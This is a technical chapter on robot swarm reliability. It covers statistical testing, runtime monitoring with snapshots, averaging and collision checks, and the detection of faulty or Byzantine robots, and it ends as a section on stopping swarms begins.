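Suppose a swarm fails in a fraction p of its missions, independently each time. The chance of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%. For small p, that takes about 3/p runs:

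| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free runs needed | Flying time at 20 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 20 | 59 | 20 hours |
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 hours |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 998 hours |

The first two rows match the coverage and loss requirements for the eight search drones. If one run fails, the total number of runs needed for the last claim rises from 2,995 to about 4,700. By the same formula, the six collision-free flights that Phillips and colleagues made with eight drones show only that the collision rate per flight is below 39%.

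The calculation assumes that every run uses the same program under the same range of conditions, and changing the swarm's size breaks this assumption. Eight drones form 28 pairs that could collide, while sixteen form 120. If every pair has the same small risk, doubling the swarm makes a collision about four times as likely, and crowding adds to the risk. The collective behaviour can also change. For instance, Brambilla and colleagues' revised gathering rule worked reliably with 10 simulated robots but hardly ever with 50. Jin and colleagues tested PhySwarm with 8 to 48 simulated robots but only eight real ones, so their physical trials provide no direct evidence for larger swarms.

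The count of test runs also has to start over when the robot or setting changes. When Imran and colleagues ran their Fireworks program on three kinds of robots, all three produced the pattern, but one cycle took 7.6 seconds on the human-sized robots and 26.9 seconds on the drones. The program measured time in control steps, and the drones completed only 5.9 steps per second, compared with 21 for the human-sized robots. If each cycle had to finish within 10 seconds, the human-sized robots would meet the deadline and the drones would miss it.

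Smaller changes can matter too. When Francesca and colleagues added Chocolate to their comparison, they repeated the real-robot trials of the older programs. By then, the robots, batteries and lights had aged, the team had updated the robots' firmware, and the arena had moved.

Testers can include several swarm sizes and settings in one series of runs, but the result then applies to that mixture. If 299 of 2,995 runs without a failure used sixteen drones and the rest used eight, the full series supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but the sixteen-drone runs alone support only a rate below 1 in 100.

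## Monitoring the swarm while it runs

Tests can't cover every wind, fault and arrangement that a swarm may meet, so somebody also has to check during the mission that the swarm meets its specification. This is hard because nobody sees the whole swarm at one instant. A robot detects its neighbours and receives whatever radio messages get through. An operator sees reports that arrive late and with gaps. If a search drone flies at 5 metres per second and its last report is 2 seconds old, it may be up to 10 metres from its point on the operator's map. Each drone's point is out of date by a different amount.

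Sending all the data to one computer brings back a single point of failure. *Tutorial on Dynamic Average Consensus* (Kia, Van Scoy and colleagues, 2018) points out that the delay and the memory needed also grow with the size of the group. Fully self-organised monitoring needs no central computer, but according to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), it would have limited accuracy and might react slowly.

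### Snapshots without a common clock

Suppose the eight search drones have divided their 64 cells equally and can hand cells over by radio. To check that every cell still has an owner, a monitor adds up the number of cells each drone reports. If drone A reports 8 cells and then hands one to B, which reports 9, the total is 65. If A instead reports after sending the cell and B reports before receiving it, the total is 63. No cell was duplicated or lost in either case, but the totals are wrong because the drones reported at different moments.

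The standard solution dates from 1985, when Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, described a method that needs no common clock. It uses a special message, the marker:

1. Any robot can start. It records its own state and sends a marker to every robot it can send to, before any other message.
2. A robot that receives its first marker records its own state and sends out markers in the same way.
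3. It then notes every message that arrives from each other robot before that robot's marker does. These messages were in transit, and they belong to the snapshot.
4. Once every robot has received all its markers, the robots pass their records on, and anyone who collects them has the snapshot.

The recorded cells now add up to the correct total of 64, whether A records its count before or after handing a cell to B. If A records 8 cells and then hands one over, its marker reaches B before the cell does, so B records its own 8 first. If A hands the cell over and then records 7, B either records 9 or notes the cell as in transit.

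Chandy and Lamport compare their snapshot method to photographers piecing together a picture of a sky full of migrating birds. The recorded state may never have existed at any instant. They prove only that the system could have passed through it between the start and end of the recording. This is enough to check a stable property, which stays true once it becomes true, such as a deadlock. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, it still exists when the recording ends. If the snapshot shows none, there was none when the recording began, but one may have formed since. A snapshot is of little use for checking separation between drones, because two drones can come too close and move apart again within a second.

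The method's assumptions also fit robots badly. Every message has to arrive, and in the order sent, so one lost marker leaves the snapshot unfinished. The proof also assumes that the robots affect each other only through messages. Suppose two of the stick-pulling robots, A and B, never let go of a stick until help comes. A grips a stick, records "gripping" and sends its marker. Before the marker arrives, B helps A pull the stick out, drives on and grips another one. B then receives the marker and records "gripping" too. The snapshot shows a deadlock, although A is free to help. The designer could prevent this error by making B wait for a radio confirmation from A after each pull, because A's marker would then reach B before it grips another stick. Stigmergy also breaks the assumption, because robots influence each other through traces on the ground instead of messages.

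### Averaging between neighbours

A swarm can also estimate a group quantity continuously. *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) analyses a method in which a robot contacts one neighbour at a time and both replace their values with the mean of the two. Each exchange leaves the sum unchanged, so the values can only settle at the true average.

Suppose four drones have photographed 4, 8, 12 and 16 cells, an average of 10, and each can reach only the next one in the chain A–B–C–D.

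| Exchange | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 1: A with B, C with D | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| 2: B with C | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 3: A with B, C with D | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 4: B with C | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 5: A with B, C with D | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

If the drones know there are four of them, they can now estimate the total at 36 or 44 cells. The true total is 40. B had the exact answer after the second exchange but could not tell that it was exact. The total also counts a cell twice if two drones photographed it.

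Lost messages can make the drones agree on the wrong value as well as slow convergence. If C receives B's value in exchange 2 and moves to 10, but C's reply is lost, B stays at 6. The sum drops from 40 to 36, and the drones go on to agree on 9 instead of 10. *Distributed Algorithms for Consensus and Coordination* (2011) warns that robots on unreliable links can agree on a value other than the average, so their agreement is no evidence that the value is correct.

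Robots can recover from lost messages by sending running totals. *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) builds on this technique. Each robot gives away shares of its value, and each message contains the sum of all the shares given to that recipient so far. If B's shares for C are 3, 2 and 1, B sends 3, 5 and 6. If the 5 is lost, C subtracts 3 from 6 to get the total of the last two shares.

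Most quantities that matter in a mission keep changing while the robots average them. Kia and colleagues simulated six agents in a ring that took a new measurement every 2 seconds. When the agents restarted the averaging with each measurement, their estimates never settled before the next one. A method that kept the earlier estimates and added each change in the measurements followed the average closely. For one such method, the long-run error is at most γ/λ, where γ measures how fast the robots' values change relative to each other and λ measures how well connected the network is. For four robots, λ is 0.59 in a chain and 4 if they all communicate directly with each other, so the chain's bound is almost seven times larger.

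A robot that leaves causes a lasting error. If D crashes after exchange 3, the other three settle on 9.3, although their own counts average 8. They have to restart the calculation to correct this.

*Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan and Julius, 2020) uses averaging to check a timed rule. In its simulation, ten robots carried supplies from a warehouse, and the swarm's centre was not allowed to stay in the warehouse for more than 1,000 time steps. Each robot estimated the centre's position and calculated a bound on its expected error. Its confidence was then at least 1 − (error bound ÷ margin), where the margin is the distance from the estimated centre to the warehouse boundary. If the estimated centre is 50 units outside the boundary and the error bound is 5, a robot can be at least 90% confident that the centre is outside. At 10 units, the figure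 drops to 50%.

The robots' confidence that the swarm was obeying the rule stayed above 90% while the swarm was away delivering, and was zero when it overstayed. However, a robot also reports zero when its estimate is too uncertain to support any conclusion. The swarm's centre can also be a misleading measure, because it lies inside the warehouse when the robots are spread in a ring around it. The printed formula is stricter than the rule in words. A swarm that returned from a short trip and had been back for only 850 steps would break the formula but not the rule in words. The method also requires every robot to know a communication network that never changes, but a moving swarm's network changes constantly.

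### Eight drones that check for collisions

Averaging takes many exchanges, which is too slow to prevent a collision. Phillips and colleagues tested a faster local check outdoors on eight identical four-rotor drones, each with a small Raspberry Pi computer and a low-power radio. Every 0.5 seconds, each drone starts a new round:

1. It computes its reachable set for the next 4 seconds, simplified to a box. The calculation projects the drone's measured position and velocity forward and allows for errors of 1.5 metres and 1.5 metres per second.
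2. It broadcasts the box and the time at which it computed it.
3. When another drone's box arrives, it discards the box if the 4 seconds have already passed. Otherwise it checks whether the two boxes overlap.
4. If they do, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

A box must be large enough to be safe but not so large that it causes false alarms. The drone tightens the box by dividing the 4 seconds into shorter and shorter steps until its computing time runs out. In one comparison, two drones' boxes overlapped when computed in 1 millisecond but not when computed in 50. The team chose 5 milliseconds because further refinement would have tightened the boxes by less than the GPS error.

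The drones flew a tracking mission over 7,800 square metres. The ground station then sent all of them to the same point at the same height, as a faulty controller might. Across 140 vehicle flights, including six flights by the full swarm, the drones detected all 140 forced collisions an average of 3.2 seconds ahead and avoided every one.

If the 140 attempts were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 2.1% of such collisions. Drones in the same flight share wind and radio conditions, so the evidence is weaker. The average also doesn't show how short the shortest warning was.

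The slow part was the radio. One complete check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds, of which the broadcast took roughly 300 to 500. The worst times on any drone show the same imbalance:

| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the box | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Broadcasting it | 970 ms | 2,772 ms |
| Decoding a received box | 0.13 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Checking for overlap | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |

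In the first phase, the software started a new refinement whenever any time was left, so it overran its 5-millisecond limit threefold. For the second phase, the team made it predict whether the next refinement would fit. Meanwhile, the worst broadcast delays grew from 0.6–1 second, depending on the drone, to 1.9–2.8 seconds. A box that arrives 2.8 seconds late has only 1.2 seconds left. Two drones flying head-on at their top speed of 10 metres per second would be about 24 metres apart when it arrived, and each would have to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared.

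Phillips and colleagues calculated that the onboard computer could handle 3,968 drones by dividing the time left in each round by the time needed per received box. The worst times in the table give about 3,400 for the first phase and only about 630 for the second, when checking for overlap took far longer. The team stresses that the radio would fail well before any of these limits. Eight drones send 16 boxes a second over a shared network, and 3,968 would send 7,936.

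### Lost messages

On average, each drone received only about 60% of the boxes it should have. If a box doesn't arrive, the drone detects no collision, so a lost message looks the same as a safe one. The team's remedy was to choose the length of a round so that five boxes go out before a collision predicted 4 seconds ahead. If losses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. (The same loss rate affects any stop command sent over such a radio.)

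The published formula for the length of a round has a sign error. It adds the broadcast delay to the 4 seconds before dividing by four, but the paper's definitions require subtracting it. With a delay of half a second, the printed formula allows rounds of 1.125 seconds, and the fifth box would leave half a second after the collision. The corrected formula gives 0.875 seconds, but the fifth box would still arrive only at the moment of impact, so a designer also has to subtract braking time.

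The team's choice of 0.5-second rounds is better than either version. With a half-second delay, the fifth box arrives 1.5 seconds before the collision. With the worst delay of 2.8 seconds, only three boxes arrive in time, and the chance of receiving at least one drops to 94%. Bursts of losses, for instance while one drone's body blocks its antenna, would lower all these figures.

The full-swarm test also depended less on reliable radio reception than an ordinary encounter between two drones does. When eight drones converge on one point, a drone brakes if it receives a box from any of the other seven. At a 60% reception rate, the chance of that in a single round is 99.8%, compared with 60% when two drones meet alone.

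### Filters that change a command only when they must

Braking whenever two boxes overlap makes drones in a crowded swarm stop more often than they need to. Two search drones approaching each other at 5 metres per second each would stop about 40 metres apart, even if both were about to turn away. The roboticist Magnus Egerstedt saw the effect of over-cautious safety software in groups of a hundred robots. "So the robots just stop doing stuff," he told Inside Science in *Teams Of Robots Coordinate Tight, Crash-less Maneuvers* (2016).

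His group's alternative is a filter between a robot's program and its motors. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, count two robots as safe if they could still brake in time, which means that

closing speed ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)),

where a₁ and a₂ are the robots' maximum accelerations, d is the distance between them and D the distance they must keep. The gap between the permitted and the actual closing speed is the safety margin, h. This margin is the barrier function. The filter allows h to shrink at a rate of at most γh³, where γ is a constant that the designer sets. A large margin may therefore shrink quickly, but a margin of zero may not shrink at all. If the program's command meets this condition for every neighbour, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter calculates the closest command that does.

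If D is 3 metres and each of the two search drones can brake at 2 metres per second squared, they may close at 10 metres per second until they are 15.5 metres apart, though the filter starts to slow them earlier. That is much less than 40 metres, partly because the 4-second boxes also allow for GPS errors and slow radio. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2019) extended the filter to uncertain measurements and movements in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*. Their version, which they tested in simulation, keeps the robots safe with a chosen probability if the errors have a maximum size.

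The filter doesn't need a central computer. Wang and colleagues set each robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision in proportion to its acceleration limit, and in one version a robot needs only its own limits and what it senses of its neighbours. They tested the approach on one larger and three smaller wheeled robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside researchers remotely run their own programs on real robots. The filter protects the robots from any code they submit, and in one experiment ten robots swapped places without colliding.

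The guarantee depends on both robots braking as expected. If one of the two drones loses its brakes when they are 15.5 metres apart, they will still be closing at 7 metres per second when they are 3 metres apart. Carlo Pinciroli, a swarm researcher outside the project, told Inside Science that he wanted to see tests with much larger groups and with robots that break down.

A filter also changes the collective behaviour. When Egerstedt's robots swapped places, they circled each other tightly before moving on, which nobody had programmed them to do. A proof or test of the unfiltered rule therefore may not apply to the filtered swarm. For example, the filter may change the command that turns an alpha robot back towards its neighbours.

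### Alarms for the whole group

Neither the boxes nor the filter can detect that a well-coordinated swarm is covering the wrong area. If someone enters the corner of the search field 100 metres too far east and all eight drones load the same map, they will search a square of the right size, keep their distance and mark all 64 cells as seen. But they will have missed the 16 cells on the western edge and photographed only 48 of the field's 64 cells, when 61 are required. A collision check can't detect the error because it uses only the distances between drones, which stay the same when every drone is off by the same amount.

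Some group failures can't be detected by any single robot, even when every robot's information is correct. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) simulated a group in which each robot could send up to 500 bytes by radio and the whole group up to 900. Four robots sent 300 bytes each, which was within their individual limits but brought the total to 1,200. Only a monitor that added up the robots' reports could raise an alarm. A limit on how many robots may be in one zone can be broken in the same way if each robot is allowed to enter.

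A monitor that combines robots' reports must detect when one is missing. In the system by Kekatos and colleagues, robots number their reports so that gaps can be detected, and a separate clock is used to detect when a robot has gone silent. The monitor outputs "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and it changes "no violation" to "unknown" when evidence is missing. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with a central monitor that ignored gaps, using four missions under normal operation, with a lost report and with a silent robot. The simpler monitor wrongly reported "no violation" 9 times out of 18, and the new one never did. The rule therefore works as designed, but an "unknown" verdict does not detect a violation, and an operator still has to decide how to respond. The final verdict also comes from one central monitor, so the system is not fully decentralized.

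With radios as poor as those of Phillips and colleagues, the result would usually be "unknown". If each of eight reports has a 60% chance of arriving, all eight arrive only 1.7% of the time. Having every drone send its report five times raises this to 92%, again assuming independent losses, but takes about 2.5 seconds at one report per round. That delay is acceptable for a coverage check but too long for a collision check.

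Incomplete evidence can still settle some questions. If the reports that arrived add up to more than 900 bytes, the group has broken its limit, whatever the others contain. In contrast, reports from six drones can prove that the swarm has met a coverage requirement of 61 photographed cells, but not that it has missed it.

An alarm that goes off only at the 20-minute coverage deadline comes too late to be useful. The designer can add earlier milestones, such as 30 cells covered after 10 minutes, based on what a healthy swarm normally achieves by then in simulation.

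None of this, including averaging and perfect snapshots, would catch the misplaced search field, because the drones' reports would be complete, on time and consistent with each other. The monitor needs a reference that doesn't come from the shared map, such as landmarks in the photographs or a surveyed beacon at the corner of the field. An outside reference also helps when a single robot reports something false, although the monitor then has to work out which robot is at fault.

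## Finding faulty and hostile robots

The simplest model of swarm reliability treats a swarm as working as long as one robot runs, but a single robot can't produce a collective behaviour. In this model, if each robot fails with probability p, independently of the others, all N fail with probability pᴺ. For ten robots with a p of 10%, that is one in ten billion. This low probability doesn't support the common argument that a swarm has no need to find its faulty robots because there are always enough others to carry on.

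### A robot that holds the others back

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested the argument on a task that needs several robots. Ten e-pucks travel as a group towards an infrared beacon, although none of them can sense its direction. Each robot detects only whether the beacon's light reaches it or is blocked by other robots. Lit robots keep slightly further from their neighbours than shaded ones, and this difference moves the group towards the beacon. To keep the group together, a robot that has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turns towards the infrared flashes of the others. A group of fewer than five robots does not reliably travel.

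The swarm therefore works only if at least k of its N robots do. The probability of this is

R = Σ C(N, i) sⁱ (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N,

where s = e^(−t/M) is the chance that one robot still works after time t, and M is the mean time before a robot fails. Bjerknes and Winfield set M to 8 hours, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots. With k = 5, ten robots have a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes but only 71% after five hours. Twenty robots would still have 99.8% after five hours, so on this model extra robots do help.

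The model assumes that a failed robot does no harm, but that depends on how it failed. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, assessed how six possible faults would affect five collective behaviours in a similar swarm. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect and nine had a minor one, such as a lost robot wandering about. The other six were serious, and in all of them a robot stopped travelling while its radio kept working. Its neighbours still count it as a member and stay near it, so it anchors the swarm. A total loss of power has the mildest effect on the group because the robot becomes just an obstacle.

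Robots whose wheels stop working do little harm if the swarm only has to stay together, as with the alpha algorithm, but they matter when the swarm has to travel somewhere. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms can fairly be called robust, and that designers don't need to make a special effort to achieve this.

Bjerknes and Winfield then caused such failures on purpose in their ten e-pucks, and measured how long the rest of the group took to get away from the failed robots. They ran ten trials of each kind:

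| Failure | Mean time to get away | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s | swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 trials |

A robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by about a minute, which is small compared with the variation between trials. A robot whose motors failed delayed it by nine minutes, because its infrared signals kept attracting the others. In one trial with two such motor failures, two healthy robots stayed trapped beside the failed ones, and only six of the ten robots reached the beacon.

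Larger swarms take longer to escape. The group's width grows with √N and its speed falls with √N, so the escape time grows in proportion to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. The number of robots that break down per minute also grows with N. The number that break down during one escape therefore grows roughly with N². Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm can cope as long as no more than 10% of its robots fail in that time, since one failure in ten was survivable and two often were not. Their formula then gives:

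| Robots | Escape time | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 min | 17 | 8 | 0.5% |

With more reliable robots, the problem appears at a larger swarm size. The swarm's reliability would fall to 90% at about 70 robots with an M of 24 hours, compared with about 20 robots with an M of 8 hours.

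Only the ten-robot escape time comes from an experiment. The model extrapolates everything else, treats every failure as the worst kind, and applies the 10% tolerance to swarms that nobody has tested. The exact sizes are therefore doubtful, but the general argument is much stronger. If recovery gets slower and breakdowns become more frequent as a swarm grows, the swarm will stop working at some size.

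Redundancy can still work when the swarm is designed for it. Varadharajan, Adams and Beltrame (2019), in *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms*, simulated robots that form radio chains from a base to distant targets, with a set number of spare links. When a robot stops responding, the robots on either side of the gap move towards each other and reconnect. The swarm reached its targets even when up to 70% of the robots in the chains failed. However, the repair begins only when a robot stops responding, so it suits dead robots better than ones that still transmit but cannot move.

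### Flashing in step

*From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a method that also detects faulty robots by a missing signal. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing when it sees a neighbour flash, until the whole group flashes together, as some fireflies do. After that, if a robot stays dark when it should flash, its neighbours treat it as faulty.

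In trials with real robots and in simulation, the robots detected failed members correctly and quickly enough to be useful. When failed robots received simulated repairs, the group survived fairly high failure rates.

The method detects a robot that has stopped flashing, but it misses the more serious fault of dead motors, because a robot that can't move can go on flashing. Christensen's *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* partly solves this by having a robot check itself. He recorded the sensor readings of real robots in three tasks, with and without introduced faults, and trained neural networks to tell the two apart. A robot that finds a fault in itself deliberately stops flashing, so its neighbours treat it like a dead one. This works for faults that resemble those in the training data, provided that the faulty robot's computer still runs and its program signals faults truthfully.

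### Letting the neighbours vote

Robots can also judge each other by what they do. In the method of Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, nobody has to tell the robots what a fault looks like:

1. Each robot watches its neighbours and answers six yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it has others close by, whether it is moving, and whether it turns when others are near.
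2. A program modelled on the immune system compares the answers. Patterns that many robots show count as normal, and rare patterns count as abnormal.
3. After nine seconds of observation, the robots vote for one second. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the verdict and passes it on.

The team simulated 20 e-pucks in an arena 3 metres square, with one faulty robot in each run. They combined seven faults with five normal behaviours and ran each combination 20 times for ten minutes. When all the robots shared one behaviour, such as flocking or gathering, the swarm's verdict on the faulty robot was correct for the following share of the time:

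| Fault | Share of time detected |
|---|---|
| One or both motors dead, or front proximity sensors stuck at maximum or giving random values | 89% |
| Front proximity sensors reading nothing | 55% |
| Wrong distances and directions to other robots | 32% |

The method therefore detects the motor failures that anchored the e-pucks. Most misses occur because the fault doesn't change how the robot behaves. A robot that cannot sense obstacles looks normal if the others all move out of its way. The swarm also misses a broken sensor that the current task doesn't use. During foraging, the swarm detected wrong distances and directions only 1% of the time. Such a fault may go undetected until the swarm starts a task that needs the sensor.

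When every robot was healthy, the swarm wrongly flagged each one between 1% and 3% of the time, depending on the behaviour. In two of the flocking runs, up to five healthy robots took longer than the rest to find the flock, and the others flagged them in the meantime. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 1% when the whole swarm switched from one behaviour to another.

The 2% false-positive rate applies to every healthy robot, so larger swarms produce more false alarms. A swarm of 20 with one motor failure flags an average of 0.89 faulty and 0.38 healthy robots at any moment, so 70% of the alarms are correct. At the same rates, a swarm of 100 with one such failure would flag an average of about two healthy robots and 0.89 faulty ones, so most alarms would be false. If the robots shut down every member they flag, they could remove more healthy robots than faulty ones.

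Detection also takes time, averaging 51 seconds in one set of runs and 127 seconds when the robots' clocks disagreed by several seconds. The designer can shorten the observation period, but this produces more false alarms. Tarapore and colleagues tested the approach on real robots in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (2019). They noted that most earlier studies of fault detection in swarms had used only simulation.

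Voting has particular trouble with healthy robots impaired by another robot's fault. For example, an observer of the two e-pucks trapped beside the failed ones would see four robots making no progress. *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection* (Cui, 2026) proposes a way to tell the sources of faults from the victims. Each robot calculates and broadcasts an internal stress level based on its own loss of performance. It also keeps an external stress level, which rises as it receives its neighbours' broadcasts. Stress is mostly internal in a source and mostly external in a victim.

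Cui's rule isolates a robot when its total stress exceeds a limit that depends on how much of that stress is internal. Suppose two robots both have a total stress of 0.40. The first has 0.35 internal and 0.05 external stress. Because 87.5% is internal, its limit is 0.30, and it is isolated. The second has 0.08 internal and 0.32 external stress. Because only 20% is internal, its limit is 0.45, and it keeps working. An isolated robot may return once its total stress has stayed below 0.25 for three time steps.

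In simulations, this reduced the harm to healthy robots and still worked when messages were lost. However, the simulated faults suit the method. In most tests, a faulty robot's own performance declined for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before it started to affect its neighbours, so its internal stress had time to build up first. A real robot with dead motors might report no stress if it measures its performance by how many neighbours it has.

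### Recalling robots before they fail

All these methods look for faults that have already happened. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, points out that many robots wear out gradually, for instance as dirt builds up on motors and sensors, and that a robot could drive itself back for repair while it still can.

He compared two responses in simulation. Robots collected items in an arena 10 metres square for 15 minutes, while each motor and sensor degraded at its own random rate. With the reactive response, a robot that the swarm judged faulty shut down where it stood, and a replacement started from the base. With the proactive response, the faulty robot drove back to the base for maintenance or replacement.

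A robot that waits too long to return may not get home, but one that returns too early loses working time. In O'Keeffe's model, a motor in 70% condition still reaches 88% of its top speed, but one in 50% condition reaches only half, and one in 30% condition only 12%. Recalls worked best when the robot's most degraded part was in 60–80% condition. The detector O'Keeffe used flagged motor faults at a median of 63% condition and sensor faults later, at 52%.

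The table shows how many more or fewer items the swarm collected with recalls than with shutdowns, for robots with access to their own positions. "Ideal shutdown" means the simulator shut robots down at the best moment, while recalls still depended on the imperfect detector.

| Robots | Open arena, same detector | Open arena, ideal shutdown | Corridors, same detector | Corridors, ideal shutdown |
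|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +64% | −6% | +76% | −16% |
| 10 | +110% | −3% | +65% | −1% |
| 20 | +137% | +6% | +96% | +20% |

The comparisons with ideal shutdown are more informative, because the detector raises the alarm too early for a good shutdown policy. Compared with ideal shutdown, recalls add little output in an open arena, although they save the robots. Recalls help most with 20 robots in narrow corridors, where a shut-down robot can block all the others. Even in the open arena, dead robots formed clusters, because a working robot spends extra time driving around a dead one and so is more likely to fail there too.

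Recalls did badly in one case, where five robots had to stay within range of each other to find their positions. They collected 60% less with recalls than with shutdowns. Five robots were too few for this method of navigation and became stuck at the limit of their range. With shutdowns, each robot that was shut down was replaced by a fresh one, which could use the network that the others had formed.

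The wear was also much faster than in reality. If a part has an 8% chance of losing one percentage point each second, it drops to 70% in about six minutes. Wear over hours or months would leave more time for a recall, but a robot might also be much further from its base.

### Robots that send false information

A Byzantine robot sends false or inconsistent information because it is faulty or an attacker controls it. It could report a false position or give different values to different neighbours. It might also forge orders, including the stop command, which the next section covers. Methods that rely on robots to report honestly on themselves don't detect such a robot. A hostile robot can keep flashing, broadcast no stress or vote against healthy neighbours. Under Tarapore and colleagues' voting rule, six hostile robots voting together could be enough to get a healthy one judged faulty.

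Averaging is especially easy to disrupt. Suppose a robot's own value is 11 and it receives 10, 11, 12 and 50 from its neighbours. The plain average of all five values is 18.8. If the fourth neighbour keeps sending 50, all the other robots gradually move towards 50, because that neighbour is the only one that never changes its value.

Heath LeBlanc and colleagues developed a form of resilient averaging called W-MSR. The designer chooses F, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours a robot should be able to tolerate. In each round, the robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own value. With F = 1, the robot in the example discards 50 and 10 and averages 11, 11 and 12 to get 11.3.

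The robot doesn't have to know which neighbour is sending a false value, but it also discards an honest one. If all five robots in the example receive each other's values, the four honest ones eventually agree on 11.3, although their true average is 11. The method keeps the result between the lowest and highest honest values but does not guarantee the correct average. If the numbers are counts of photographed cells, the four drones would overestimate their total by about one cell.

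Resilient averaging also needs a dense network. Cui gives the typical requirement for tolerating F Byzantine robots as a (2F + 1)-robust network. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots within it, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. Tolerating one Byzantine robot therefore requires a swarm of at least five robots, each with at least three neighbours. Tolerating two requires at least nine robots, each with at least five neighbours.

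The four drones that averaged their counts along a chain in the previous section, starting with 4, 8, 12 and 16 cells, fall far short of this. With F = 1, the drone with 8 receives 4 and 12 and discards both, while the drone with 4 receives only 8 and discards it. None of the drones ever changes its value, even though all four are honest. Drones that spread out to search a large field have few neighbours, so the protection is weakest in the kind of mission many people want swarms for.

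### A shared ledger

Volker Strobel, Eduardo Castelló Ferrer, Marco Dorigo and colleagues use a blockchain instead. Every robot keeps a copy of the same ledger and applies the same rules to new entries, and nobody can secretly change an old entry. In their experiments, robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and must agree on how much of it is white, while Byzantine robots report false values.

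In a version from 2023, a robot must stake tokens on each report. It gets them back if the report agrees well enough with the others and loses them if it does not. A robot that starts with 20 tokens and stakes five each time can make four false reports before it runs out. The tokens also protect against a robot that pretends to be several, because the invented robots have no tokens. Resilient averaging lacks this protection, and with F = 1 a single robot that uses two false names can defeat it.

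The ledger takes memory, computing time and radio messages. If 100 robots each make a report every 10 seconds, a 20-minute mission produces 12,000 entries, and every robot has to receive and store all of them. Cui notes that the computation scales poorly in swarms whose members move around. If a partition cuts contact between two groups, they extend their ledgers separately. When they meet again, they have to settle on one version, and some robots' entries may no longer count.

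The ledger also introduces a dependency that all the robots share. It survives the loss of any one robot because others hold copies, but every robot follows the same rules. An error in the rule for judging reports would make the whole swarm take tokens from the wrong robots. The ledger does not physically remove robots either. A robot with dead motors that correctly reports the colour of the floor keeps its tokens and can still anchor the swarm.

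### Errors that every robot shares

Voting, resilient averaging and the token system all assume that most robots are neither faulty nor hostile. If the robot with the value 11 receives 10, 50, 50 and 50, because three neighbours have the same faulty sensor, it discards 10 and one 50, then averages the other two values with its own to get 37. In the token system, the one neighbour that reports correctly would lose its stake.

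The method of Tarapore and colleagues builds the assumption into its definition of normal behaviour, which is whatever most robots do. This is useful when a swarm changes tasks, since nobody has to describe the new behaviour to the detector. But if a software update stops the wheels of 18 robots in a swarm of 20, the detector will treat the two that still drive as abnormal. O'Keeffe's detector has the same weakness. It raises a robot's fault score when the robot's behaviour resembles a known fault, but lowers that score the more other robots behave the same way. O'Keeffe acknowledges that faulty and normal behaviour are harder to tell apart when all the robots are wearing out.

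Independent faults rarely affect a majority of a swarm. If each of 20 robots has a 5% chance of being faulty, the chance that 11 or more are faulty is about one in two billion. But robots in a swarm usually run the same program on the same hardware. If one mission in a thousand starts with a serious error in that program, a faulty majority is about two million times more likely. An attacker who finds one weakness can also use it against every robot, so a guarantee that holds only while at most a fifth of the swarm is faulty or hostile gives little protection.

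To find an error that the robots share, a detector must compare them with something other than each other. Christensen's self-test partly does this by comparing a robot with recordings from healthy runs. It would detect worn motors even if every robot had them, as long as the training data included that fault. It would not detect a wrong map or a badly chosen rule, because the hardware works normally in both cases. Detecting those errors requires an outside reference, such as the surveyed beacon that could reveal a misplaced search field.

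## Stopping the swarm

No detector finds every fault, so the people responsible for a swarm also need a way to stop all of it. A decentralized swarm has no central computer to shut down, and switching off one robot leaves the others working. Designers therefore have to build a stop function into every robot, and they must first decide what a robot does when it stops.

### Hover, land or cut power

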